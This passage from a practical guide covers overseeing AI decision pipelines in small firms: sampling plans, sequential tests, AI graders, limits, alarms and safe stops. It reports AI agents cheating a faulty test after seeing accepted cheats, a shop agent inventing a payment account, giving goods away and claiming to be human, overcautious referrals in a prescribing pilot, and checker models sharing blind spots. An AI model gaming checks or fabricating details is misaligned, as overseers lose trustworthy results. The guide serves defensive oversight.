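These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every fault she reads. If her reviewer sensitivity is *s*, she finds a fault in a random case with probability *s* × *p*, and at least one fault in the sample with probability 1 − (1 − *sp*)^*n*. If she recognises half the faults, the 64% falls to about 40%. The upper bound after a clean sample rises to about 3/(*sn*).

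| Clean cases | Weeks at 20 a week | Upper bound if she recognises every fault | Upper bound if she recognises half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 14% | 28% |
| 60 | 3 | 4.9% | 10% |
| 100 | 5 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 300 | 15 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 3,000 | 150 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

When the auditor finds faults, the agency should divide the observed rate by *s*. For this auditor, *s* is 0.5, so an observed rate of 3% (six faults in 200 cases) suggests a true rate of 6%.

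The agency can measure *s* by planting known faults, though a small test gives only a rough estimate. If the reviewer finds seven out of ten, her true sensitivity could be between about 35% and 93%. If she finds 35 out of 50, the range narrows to between 55% and 82%.

### Accepting or holding a batch

Factories use samples to decide whether to ship a batch. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed this method, acceptance sampling, at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. A plan sets a sample size *n* and a maximum number of faults *c*. If the sample has *c* faults or fewer, the batch ships; otherwise, the inspector holds the batch and checks every item. The agency can do the same if its pipeline holds the week's rejections until somebody has read the sample.

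The chance that a batch passes is the sum of the binomial probabilities of finding 0, 1 and so on up to *c* faults.

| Share of decisions that are faulty | 20 cases, tolerate 0 | 20 cases, tolerate 1 | 60 cases, tolerate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% pass | 98% | 88% |
| 2% | 67% | 94% | 66% |
| 5% | 36% | 74% | 19% |
| 10% | 12% | 39% | 1% |
| 20% | 1% | 7% | 0% |

If the agency tolerates no faults in the sample, it will hold the decisions from nearly one in five good weeks, and each time somebody will spend 30 hours reading 300 rejections. If it tolerates one fault, three out of four weeks with a 5% fault rate will pass. Only a larger sample reduces both kinds of mistake, but checking 60 cases takes 15 hours.

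Small samples are much better at catching widespread errors. If a mistyped cut-off makes half of the decisions wrong, the chance of finding at most one fault in a sample of 20 is about one in 50,000.

### Wald's sequential test

A fixed sample wastes time when the answer is already obvious. In 1943 the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test for inspecting munitions that lets the inspector stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The agency first chooses a fault rate it would accept, *p*₀, and one it would not, *p*₁. It then chooses the risk α of condemning a good pipeline and the risk β of clearing a bad one. After *n* cases with *d* faults, it calculates

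*L* = *d* × ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (*n* − *d*) × ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)).

*L* is the logarithm of how many times more probable the results are under the bad rate than under the good one. Each fault raises *L*, and each sound case lowers it slightly. The agency rejects the pipeline when *L* reaches ln((1 − β)/α), accepts it when *L* falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), and otherwise reads another case.

With fault rates of 1% and 5% and both risks at 5%, the limits are +2.94 and −2.94. A fault adds 1.61 and a sound case subtracts 0.041. Dividing these numbers by 0.041 and rounding gives a score that can be kept on paper. Each fault then adds 39, each sound case subtracts 1, and the pipeline passes at −72 or fails at +72. It passes if the first 72 cases are all sound, and each fault before it passes adds 40 cases to the wait. It fails if there are two faults in the first eight cases or three in the first 48.

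The sequential test takes about 107 cases on average if the true rate is 1% and 64 if it is 5%. A fixed plan with the same risks needs 181 cases and allows up to four faults. The sequential test takes longest when the true rate is between 1% and 5%. At 2.5% it takes about 130 cases on average, and either result is possible.

Under Wald's limits, an owner can check the results after every case because the limits account for repeated checks. With a fixed plan, an owner who keeps adding cases until the result looks good will exceed the plan's stated risk of approving a bad pipeline. If the auditor recognises only half the faults, the agency should test for observed rates of 0.5% and 2.5%, and will need a clean run of about 145 cases.

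### Reading more of the unusual cases

Most files in a random sample are ordinary. The agency can check a larger share of the cases where it expects trouble and still get a fair estimate, as long as it gives every case some chance of selection and weights each selected case in inverse proportion to that chance.

Suppose that 60 of the 300 weekly rejections are unusual, with foreign certificates, two-column CVs or scores just below the cut-off. Each week the auditor reads 12 of these, or one in five, and eight of the 240 ordinary ones, or one in 30. After ten weeks she has found 12 faults among the 120 unusual cases she read and one among the 80 ordinary cases. The raw fault rate is 13 in 200, or 6.5%. Each unusual case she read represents five rejections and each ordinary case represents 30, so the estimated number of faults is 12 × 5 + 1 × 30 = 90 out of 3,000 rejections, or 3%. Without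 this weighting, the agency's estimate would be more than twice as high.

The estimate is only slightly more precise than one from 200 random rejections, and a third of it comes from a single file. But the auditor finds 13 faults to learn from, instead of the six she would expect from a random sample. If she dropped the ordinary cases, she would never discover a kind of fault nobody had thought of.

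### Estimating with an AI grader

The agency could also have a second AI model reread every CV and judge whether the decision was right. This grader is inexpensive but makes mistakes. In 2023 Angelopoulos and colleagues described prediction-powered inference, a way to combine many machine judgements with a few human ones. Its simplest version estimates the share of faulty decisions by taking the share of all cases that the grader flags, adding the share of a random sample that a person finds faulty, and subtracting the share of that sample that the grader flags.

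Suppose the grader flags 3.4% of the 3,000 rejections from ten weeks. A recruiter reads 200 of them at random and finds six faults (3%). The grader also flags six of the 200 (3%), including five of the recruiter's six. The estimated fault rate is the grader's overall rate plus the recruiter's sample rate minus the grader's sample rate, or 3.4% + 3% − 3% = 3.4%, plus or minus about 1.4 percentage points. The recruiter's 200 readings alone would give 3%, plus or minus about 2.4 points. Matching the smaller margin without the grader would take nearly 400 more human readings.

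A worse grader can widen the margin of error. Suppose it flags 8% of all rejections, and in the sample of 200 it flags five of the six real faults plus ten sound decisions. The estimate is 8% + 3% − 7.5% = 3.5%, which is still about right because the human sample corrects for the grader flagging too many decisions. But the margin grows to about 3.2 points, so the agency would have done better to ignore the grader. Roughly, a grader helps only if its verdicts differ from the person's in fewer cases than there are faults.

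The correction works only if the recruiter checks a random sample and judges each case independently. If she reads only the flagged cases, she can't learn what the grader misses. If she sees the grader's verdict first, she may repeat its mistakes in the figures meant to correct them. A correction from last spring may also be wrong if the grader or pipeline has changed since.

Errors that the grader shares with the pipeline are the hardest to detect. If the pipeline drops foreign nursing registrations and the grader reads the same extracted record instead of the CV, the grader will approve every resulting rejection. If these errors make up 1% of the total, a human sample of 20 has an 82% chance of containing none, in which case the estimate will leave them out. The grader should therefore work from the original document and preferably use a model from a different company than the pipeline's.

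### Staged review in Utah

Two medical AI pilot programs in Utah show how a firm can move from reviewing every decision to reviewing a sample. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to process renewals of existing prescriptions. In October the state added three more AI pilots (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). One of them lets Nolla Health's AI issue first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The details for Nolla come from the company's announcement, as quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), and those for Doctronic come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

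| | Nolla, first acne prescriptions | Doctronic, renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Review before the prescription takes effect | Two physicians approve each one for the first 100 patients | Physicians review each one for the first 250 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly | The next 1,000 patients |
| Sampling | 10% each month, plus every escalation or side effect | 5–10% each month, plus quarterly analysis of escalated cases |
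| Condition for moving on | 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, written state approval | Measures such as agreement with physicians, without a stated pass mark |

Nolla's pass mark works like an acceptance sampling plan that tolerates five disagreements in 100 cases. If each patient gets one prescription, a system with a true physician agreement rate of 93% has a 29% chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 95% has a 38% chance of failing. A later check on 400 cases would pass the weaker system about 7% of the time. For serious adverse events, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the event rate after 100 patients without one, and 0.6% after 500. Those bounds would be weak for a dangerous drug, but Nolla chose acne because it considers the treatment well understood and low risk.

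Doctronic's first results show how much a fault rate can depend on the reviewer. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the company's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They asked for more information on the other 9%, which a second physician then reviewed. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The fault rate is therefore 9% if the first physician's objection is enough and 3% if both must object.

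The second figure is also biased in the system's favour, because a second physician reviewed only the objections, which could lower the number of objections but not raise it. Doctronic would have had to give a second physician some of the approved renewals as well to avoid this bias. The state has begun an independent review.

The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, who judged 31% of those referrals overcautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's view that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. The recruitment agency has more reason to worry about overcaution, because its pipeline sends a rejection letter to any applicant it doesn't approve, while Doctronic's AI sends any renewal it doesn't approve to a physician. To copy Utah's arrangement, the agency would have to let the pipeline pass applicants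 by itself and send all 300 would-be rejections to a recruiter.

In its three-month account, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also wrote that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic graded its disagreements with clinicians by medical risk, and none was worse than "minor-to-moderate". Grading by severity is useful in any sampling scheme, since ten misspelt names matter less than one lost job.

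Fierce Healthcare describes Doctronic's second phase as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review all of the next 1,000 patients' renewals. If the physicians find nothing wrong, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.3% after 1,000 reviews, but 3% after the roughly 100 that a 10% check would cover.

Both companies have physicians to do this work and answer to a state office. The office can end Doctronic's agreement at any time, and Nolla needs its written approval for each new stage. But the office doesn't do the monitoring for them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for that. An ordinary small firm wants to free up the hours its checks take, and it has to decide for itself when to relax them.

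### A weekly plan for the agency

The agency can reduce that temptation by writing its rules down before it sees any results. The plan samples from the 300 weekly rejections, because wrongful rejections do the most harm. It takes seven of the firm's roughly 120 weekly staff hours.

| Task | Cases | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Read random rejections, judging the CV before seeing the score | 20 | 5 |
| Read unusual rejections | 4 | 1 |
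| Read planted faults, mixed in with the rest | 2 | 0.5 |
| Record results, update the running score, search for similar cases | – | 0.5 |

Only the 20 random cases count towards the running score in Wald's test. The unusual cases are used to find new kinds of fault, and the planted ones to measure how often the reviewer catches faults. Complaints from applicants are also left out of the score, because people who complain are not a random sample. A colleague reads every apparent fault before it counts, and occasionally a case the reviewer approved, to correct both faults wrongly flagged and faults missed.

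Starting up takes longer because the test needs at least 72 random cases. At 15 minutes each, 72 cases take 18 hours, which three people could finish in a week. The pipeline holds every rejection for a recruiter until the score first reaches −72. After that, it holds each week's rejections only until the reviewer has finished the sample. If that takes until Friday, applicants wait a few days for a rejection, which few of them will mind.

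The agency stops sending rejections if it finds two or more faults in one week's 20 cases or if the running score reaches +72. The weekly limit catches sudden failures, and the score catches slow ones. Whenever the pipeline passes on its score, the score resets to zero. With a true fault rate of 1%, the two rules together would stop a good pipeline roughly once a year, which seems tolerable. If the planted cases show that the reviewer misses many faults, the agency should recalculate the limits.

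A single fault doesn't stop the pipeline, but the agency still withdraws that rejection and searches its logs for others like it. After a stop, it does the following:

1. Keep the unsent rejections on hold and compare the faulty files for a common cause, such as a lost licence or a misread date.
2. Search earlier weeks for the same cause, reread those CVs, and write to anyone the pipeline wrongly rejected.
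3. Correct the pipeline and rerun it on the held applications.
4. Start the score again from zero under the start-up rules.

If nobody can find the cause, a recruiter reads all 300 rejections. The agency should decide in advance which other work it would drop that week. Otherwise it will be tempted to call the bad sample a fluke.

A new model, a rewritten prompt or a different cut-off also resets the count of clean checks to zero. Fifteen clean weeks put the old version's fault rate below about 1%, but after one clean week with the new version the upper bound is 14% again, because the earlier checks tested a different system. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford gave a similar warning about Utah, that vendors may significantly change a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny as before. Doctronic's phases depend on the number of patients, not on the version of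 the software, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The 91% agreement rate was measured before any such tuning.

Stored cases can shorten the restart. If a recruiter has already judged 300 old CVs, the agency can run the new version on them overnight and compare its decisions with the old version's. Where the two agree, the recruiter's earlier judgement still applies. If they differ on 12 cases, she can settle those in three hours. This comparison shows what the update broke on familiar kinds of CV, but not how the new version handles other kinds. If the agency adjusts the prompt until all 300 come out right, it must not then count them as a test.

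### People outside the sample

Sampling estimates how often the pipeline is wrong, but it doesn't directly protect people whose cases aren't in the sample. If 5% of the agency's 300 weekly rejections are faulty, that affects 15 people a week. A random sample of 20 will include one of them on average, and the other 14 will get their rejection letters unless the sample triggers a stop. At that fault rate, the agency may need several weeks to notice the problem. It can then find some of the people affected, but its clients may already have filled the jobs.

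Errors that affect small groups can go unnoticed for longer. If the pipeline wrongly rejects two nurses with foreign certificates every week, a weekly sample of 20 decisions has a 13% chance of including at least one of them. After ten weeks the chance rises to 75%, but by then 20 nurses have been wrongly rejected. Sampling at this rate is impractical for very rare faults. To put an upper bound of one in 1,000 on how often a fault occurs, the agency would need to check 3,000 cases without finding one, which would take nearly three years at 20 a week.

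A sample of this size also can't test for discrimination. To distinguish reliably between a wrongful rejection rate of 3% in one group and 6% in another, the agency would have to read about 750 cases from each. The UK regulator nevertheless expects firms that automate recruitment to carry out monthly bias reviews, according to Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026). The agency would do better to compare pass rates between groups across all of the month's 1,700 or so decisions. This takes no reading, but it requires data on applicants' sex or ethnicity. The reviewer can use a gap in pass rates to choose which files to open, though a gap doesn't prove discrimination.

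### Whether unsampled decisions are solely automated

The UK and EU rules on solely automated decisions apply to each decision, not to a firm's process as a whole. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the test is whether there was meaningful human involvement "in the taking of the decision", and the ICO's draft guidance uses almost the same test. A decision on an application outside the sample is still solely automated, however carefully a recruiter read the 20 in it, because nobody took part in making that decision. The result is the same under the EU's Article 22, which also refers to a single decision.

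If a recruiter reads a sampled CV while the rejection is on hold and can change the outcome, she is meaningfully involved and the decision is not solely automated. If she reads it after the rejection letter has gone out, the original decision was still solely automated, even if her review leads to a new one.

Reading a sample before releasing the batch probably doesn't make the agency's recruiter involved in all 300 rejections. The best argument that it does is that no letter goes out until she releases the batch, so she can stop every one. But under the European authorities' guidelines, the person should consider all the relevant data, and she hasn't opened 280 of the files, so she has judged the pipeline rather than those applicants. The Court of Justice also refused in *SCHUFA* to read "decision" so narrowly that people would lose their protection, and it would probably be just as reluctant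 to accept one click as 300 human decisions. No court has ruled on sampling itself.

In the UK, the agency should therefore treat every rejection as solely automated and give everyone the required information and the chance to challenge the result. It could in theory leave out the few applicants whose CVs a recruiter read in time, but sending two kinds of notice would take more effort than it saved. In the EU, the prohibition still applies to an agency without valid consent or another exception, whether it checks 20 cases a week or 299.

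Sampling still gives the firm evidence that it meets its other legal duties. Under the GDPR's preamble, firms that profile people should use appropriate statistical procedures and minimise the risk of errors, and Dechert reports that the UK regulator expects regular testing of automated recruitment. Under the AI Act, a dated record of samples, faults and stops would help show that the person in charge monitors the pipeline and can intervene.

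## Automatic checks, limits and stops

A recruiter who reads 20 of the agency's 400 weekly applications leaves 380 unread. Software can check all 400 at any hour, but it finds only the kinds of problems someone described in advance. The table gives an example of each kind of control from the agency or the web shop.

| Control | What sets it off | What happens next | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
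| Spending limit (shop) | A refund above £50, or £300 paid out in one day | The software refuses to pay and queues the refund | The customer waits and the money stays put |
| Delay (agency) | Any rejection letter | The letter waits until ten the next morning | The letter goes out |
| Escalation (agency) | Low confidence or conflicting facts | A recruiter receives the case | After three days the applicant joins the interview list |
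| Second model (agency) | Its verdict differs from the pipeline's | The pipeline escalates the case | As above; if the second model is offline, no letters leave |
| Alarm (agency) | An unusual number of rejections | All three staff get a message | After two hours the pipeline holds every rejection |
| Stop (both) | An unanswered alarm, or a person pressing the button | No letters or payments leave, and new cases go into storage | The pipeline stays stopped |

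The last column matters most to a very small firm, where hours may pass before anyone responds. The owner has to choose each default in advance, and the safest choice is usually one she can undo. By that standard, the delay has the weakest default in the table, because the letter goes out even if nobody has looked at it.

### Limits and delays

A limit is most reliable when it is enforced outside the AI model. If the shop's owner writes "never refund more than £50" into the model's instructions, a persistent customer may still get the model to refund £80. The customer's messages cannot override the limit if the program that contacts the payment company rejects any refund above £50.

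A cap on single refunds does not limit the total paid out. A fault that issues 200 refunds of £49 overnight costs the shop £9,800. With a daily limit of £300 on total refunds, the owner can lose at most £900 over a three-day weekend away.

Spending limits protect the owner better than they protect her customers. A pipeline that wrongly refuses every refund will never reach a spending limit. To protect customers, she could let the pipeline grant small refunds by itself but hold every refusal for her to review.

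A delay helps only if somebody uses the time to catch mistakes. The agency could let the applicant do this by writing to her that it found no current nursing registration and will close her application in three days unless she sends one. Any reply would send the case to a recruiter. The nurse could then correct the mistake before the rejection took effect, even if no staff had noticed it.

### Holding back the least certain cases

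In escalation by confidence, the pipeline completes its highest-confidence cases and sends the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of all cases that the pipeline completes, and the remaining error rate is the share of those completed cases that it gets wrong.

Suppose the agency's pipeline gets 38 of the week's 400 applications wrong, or 9.5%. It holds back the least certain 10%, and these 40 applications contain about 23 of the errors, or 60%. If a recruiter reviews them perfectly, about 15 errors remain among the other 360 applications, which gives 90% coverage and an error rate of 4.2%. The review takes four hours at six minutes per application. Reviewing 40 random applications would take just as long and find about four errors.

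The benefit depends on how well confidence separates wrong cases from right ones.

| Share of the 38 faults among the 40 held cases | Faults left in 360 | Remaining error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, no better than chance | 34 | 9.5% |
| 30% | 27 | 7.4% |
| 60% | 15 | 4.2% |
| 90% | 4 | 1.1% |

A real reviewer also misses some faults. If she recognises two-thirds of those she reads, she corrects 15 of the 23 in the cases held back, and 23 of the original 38 still get through. Holding back more cases helps less and less. If the next 40 cases contain another 20% of the faults, reviewing them takes another four hours and finds eight at most.

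A model is well calibrated if it is right in about 80% of the cases to which it assigns 80% confidence. A rule that holds back the 10% of a finished batch with the lowest confidence can work even with poor calibration, as long as the ranking is right. But a pipeline that decides each case on arrival needs a fixed threshold, such as 80%. If the model assigns 95% confidence to nearly everything, including its mistakes, that threshold holds back almost nothing.

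Asking the model to say when it doesn't know has a similar weakness. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) measures how often models guess instead of declining on factual questions they don't answer correctly. In April, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but guessed on 86% of the rest. It declined to answer only about 6% of all questions, and 39% of the answers it gave were wrong. A firm that escalated only when this model declined would have missed all of those wrong answers.

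Two rival models of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, guessed less often, at rates of 50% and 36%. If 50 CVs lacked a fact that the agency's pipeline needs, a model with a rate of 86% would invent 43 answers and flag seven gaps, while one with a rate of 36% would invent 18. These rates come from hard questions that the models had to answer from memory, so they don't predict how often a model misreads a CV in front of it. A low rate also doesn't show that a model knows much. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's results page, 1%, belongs to a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B.

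The agency can choose its threshold using half of the 300 old CVs that a recruiter has already judged, then test it on the other half. A statistical method can bound the remaining error rate in this way, but, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, the bound covers only new cases that resemble the judged ones. With only 150 test cases, the estimate is also imprecise. If 135 of them clear the threshold and six of those are wrong, the estimated error rate is 4.4%, but the true rate could be almost 9%, hardly better than with no escalation.

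Confidence scores also don't reveal faults hidden by an earlier step. If the extraction step drops the nurse's registration, the scoring step can score the incomplete record correctly and with high confidence. If someone has anticipated this fault, a fixed rule can catch it by holding any case where the CV contains the word "registration" but the extracted record has no registration.

Escalated cases need a limit on how long they wait. If 40 arrive each week and the staff read 25, the queue grows by 15 a week, and after two months about 120 applicants are waiting. Sending applicants to the interview list after three days clears the queue, though some interviews will be wasted. If they were rejected after three days instead, the pipeline would still be rejecting people without human review, only later.

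### An AI shopkeeper and its AI manager

The best-documented attempt to let AI run a tiny business is a 2025 trial by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the testing firm Andon Labs. They put an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in an office lunchroom in San Francisco, with a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the office messaging system. People restocked the shelves, and Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler.

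The shop lost money. The agent quoted prices for metal cubes without doing any research and sold them below cost, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Customers persuaded it to give them discount codes and free goods. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, the agent announced an end to the codes, but it brought them back within days. For a time it also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

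Simple rules outside the model would have prevented some of this. Checkout software could have refused any price below cost, and payment details could have come from a fixed template. But at the end of March the agent began claiming to be a person who would wear a blue blazer to deliver goods, and it tried to send Anthropic's security team many emails. Nobody would have written a rule for this behavior, and Anthropic doesn't know what caused it.

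Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and new procedures. The agent could always see what it had paid for each item, and it had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. It had no access to a payment interface, so no purchase could go through without a person. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the compulsory procedures among the changes that helped most.

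It also added a second agent as "CEO" to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which also cost the shop revenue. The CEO refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the business began to make money despite the CEO. The two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until a staff member told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

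Then reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tried both setups in their newsroom. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313*, the agent repeatedly set prices to zero, approved inappropriate purchases and lost more than its initial budget. Gardhouse and colleagues put the loss at over $1,000, including a PlayStation 5 that the agent gave away, and mention an order of live fish. The newspaper's headline put the loss at "hundreds of dollars". Wilkins reports in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that the team in charge ended the trial after three weeks.

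The customers in both offices were trying to make the agent fail, and the models are now old. In June 2026 Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune (2026) that AI was "zero years away" from being able to run a vending machine business, though agents still get overwhelmed when a hundred requests arrive at once. He advised large companies to run an AI copy of the business alongside the real one and see where it fails. A small firm can test its controls in the same way before relying on them, by spending a month logging what each rule would have held.

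### Whether a second model catches different mistakes

Using a checker based on another company's model avoids the problem of a model favoring its own mistakes, though it may not remove blind spots that the models share. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images and found that models accept their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even without being told which model wrote them.

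But different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. The same was true when 20 models rated CVs against job descriptions.

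Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had picked at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, but if one firm's model rejects a good candidate, the next firm's may well do the same.

A later paper, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), tested ten AI models as judges of which of two answers was better. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, the judges together provide about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. The ten models' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right more than 90% of the time,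 but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4.

The effect on the agency could be large. Suppose the pipeline is wrong in a share *p* of cases and the checker in a share *q*. The chance that both are wrong about the same case is

*pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

With *p* at 9.5% and *q* at 10%, a checker would let through about four of the week's 38 faults if its errors were independent, and about 24 if the correlation were 0.56.

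*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Three leading models checked research reports and code against written criteria, and their sets of errors overlapped by only 16% to 21%. One model, for example, treated optional conditions as requirements. These results may differ from those of Hossain and colleagues because the tasks were different, so a firm can't assume that either figure applies to its own work. It has to count how many known faults its checker accepts.

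Adding more checkers is not a reliable fix. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was correct on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was correct on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that extra judges with the same blind spots can even make a wrong answer more likely to pass. Changing the type of checker may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for judging and found that both made mistakes in the same places.

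A second model can still be worth its small cost, though it can leave many errors undetected. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by another company's model, and running the other in a fresh session, raised this to 56.7%. This mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than its independence.

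The evidence a checker uses may matter as much as who made the checker. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge adds most when it uses evidence that the first model did not. At the agency, a program that looks the nurse up in the public register would be a better check than a second opinion on the same extracted record.

### Agents that learn to pass the check

A checker can catch a bad result without stopping the behaviour that produced it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty, and the only way to pass them all was a trick that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it.

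In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. But the other agents could see the record of submissions, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat then cheated themselves, even though nearly all the cheats they saw were labelled "rejected". When a cheat was labelled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated.

Merely describing the check also increased cheating. Of 68 agents working alone that read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated. Of 68 teammates that had an equally empty record but did not read this, four cheated. Behavior varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

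All the tasks were programming problems with a test that honest work could not pass, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Small firms can set impossible tests by accident. If the agency's software requires a start date for every job and a CV omits one, the extraction step can produce an accepted record only by inventing the date. If the developer then gives accepted records to the model as examples, it may start inventing details in other records too.

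The agency should therefore give the model an honest option when it can't find an answer, such as marking a field "not stated", which sends the case to a recruiter. It should also start each case in a new conversation. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen a cheat accepted often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, but this effect largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes.

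### Alarms and a safe stop

An alarm monitors totals instead of single cases. The agency's pipeline normally rejects about 300 of 400 applications a week. If each decision were independent, the weekly total would typically vary by about nine through chance (one standard deviation, or √(400 × 0.75 × 0.25)). An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off below 274 or above 326, and chance would trigger it less than once every several years. In practice, some vacancies attract better applicants than others, so the agency would need a wider range.

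A mistyped cut-off would set this alarm off at once, but two wrongly rejected nurses a week never would, because they would only raise the total from 300 to 302. A firm needs random samples as well as alarms because they catch different faults.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to stop in a safe state, so just cutting the power is not enough. For the agency, this means that letters stop going out but new applications are still stored. During a stop, the shop should keep sending an automatic acknowledgement that gives customers a realistic date for a reply.

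If the pipeline stopped after paying a refund but before recording it, it may pay the refund again when it restarts. Giving each refund a unique reference number prevents this if the payment company rejects repeated numbers. The owner should also be able to stop the pipeline even if it doesn't respond to commands, by cancelling the secret key that gives it access to the payment account.

A pipeline can also be set to stop unless somebody regularly confirms that they are paying attention. If the shop's owner hasn't opened the log for three days, payments pause until she does. This covers times when she is ill or on holiday, which no alarm can detect. She loses some sales if she forgets, and opening the log doesn't prove that she read it.

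Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that automatic shutdown and rollback will work for AI agents. Someone must specify the trigger for a shutdown in advance, which is often impossible when an agent meets new situations. Rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and some actions, such as sending a letter, have none.

The first objection is weaker for limits on effects, because the owner can cap what a pipeline pays without foreseeing why it might overpay. She can also list the actions the agent may take instead of those it may not. Nobody at Anthropic would have thought to forbid onion contracts, but an agent permitted only to sell listed goods at listed prices could not have signed one. Such a list makes an agent less useful, and it does not prevent harm done through permitted actions. The agency's pipeline, for example, must be allowed to reject applicants, so the list would not prevent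 a harmful rejection.

Delaying an action keeps it reversible for a few hours, and issuing a refund as store credit keeps it reversible for longer. If neither is possible and a mistake would do serious harm, the remaining option is for a person to approve the action first.

### Whether limits set in advance are oversight

Baum and colleagues call this kind of control anticipatory oversight and describe it as a repeating cycle. A person sets the agent's purposes, its limits and the conditions for handing work over to a human. The agent works within these rules, and the person then inspects what happened and revises them. They see no other practical way to direct an agent that handles dozens of items an hour, because approving each action would defeat the purpose of using the agent.

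For this cycle to work, the software must let the person express reasons and exceptions, not just flat prohibitions. Its log must show how the agent's actions relate to those reasons, both in single cases and across many, in a form the person has time to read. It must also apply changes promptly and reliably. A shop owner can state a rule and its exception in one sentence, such as "be generous to regular customers, unless they claim every month", but she won't know whether the model follows it until she looks at a few weeks of refunds.

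Baum and colleagues accept that written limits and regular log entries can look like control even when nobody exercises any. They think their demands make empty oversight easier to recognise but can't prevent it. They also concede that the cycle takes regular time and attention. Most sole traders would have to do this work without support, and Baum and colleagues concede that a deployment that requires this much of an unsupported person will fail in practice even if the software is sound.

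They present limits as a complement to human intervention, not a replacement for it. The two are connected by the conditions under which the pipeline hands a decision to a person. If the shop's pipeline escalates a refund at three in the morning and nobody answers, a default that the owner chose weeks ago determines what happens until she wakes.

Limits are part of oversight only if the owner regularly checks what the pipeline is doing and corrects it when needed. Otherwise they are a substitute for oversight. If she reads the log, finds that the pipeline has been refusing customers who write poor English, and changes its instructions, she is overseeing it, though too late for the customers it has already turned away. If she set a £50 cap in January and hasn't looked since, the cap still limits her losses, but nobody is overseeing the pipeline. A dated list of the limits she has changed,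 with the cases that prompted each change, would show whether she is overseeing it.

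## What AI providers can see, do and are required to do

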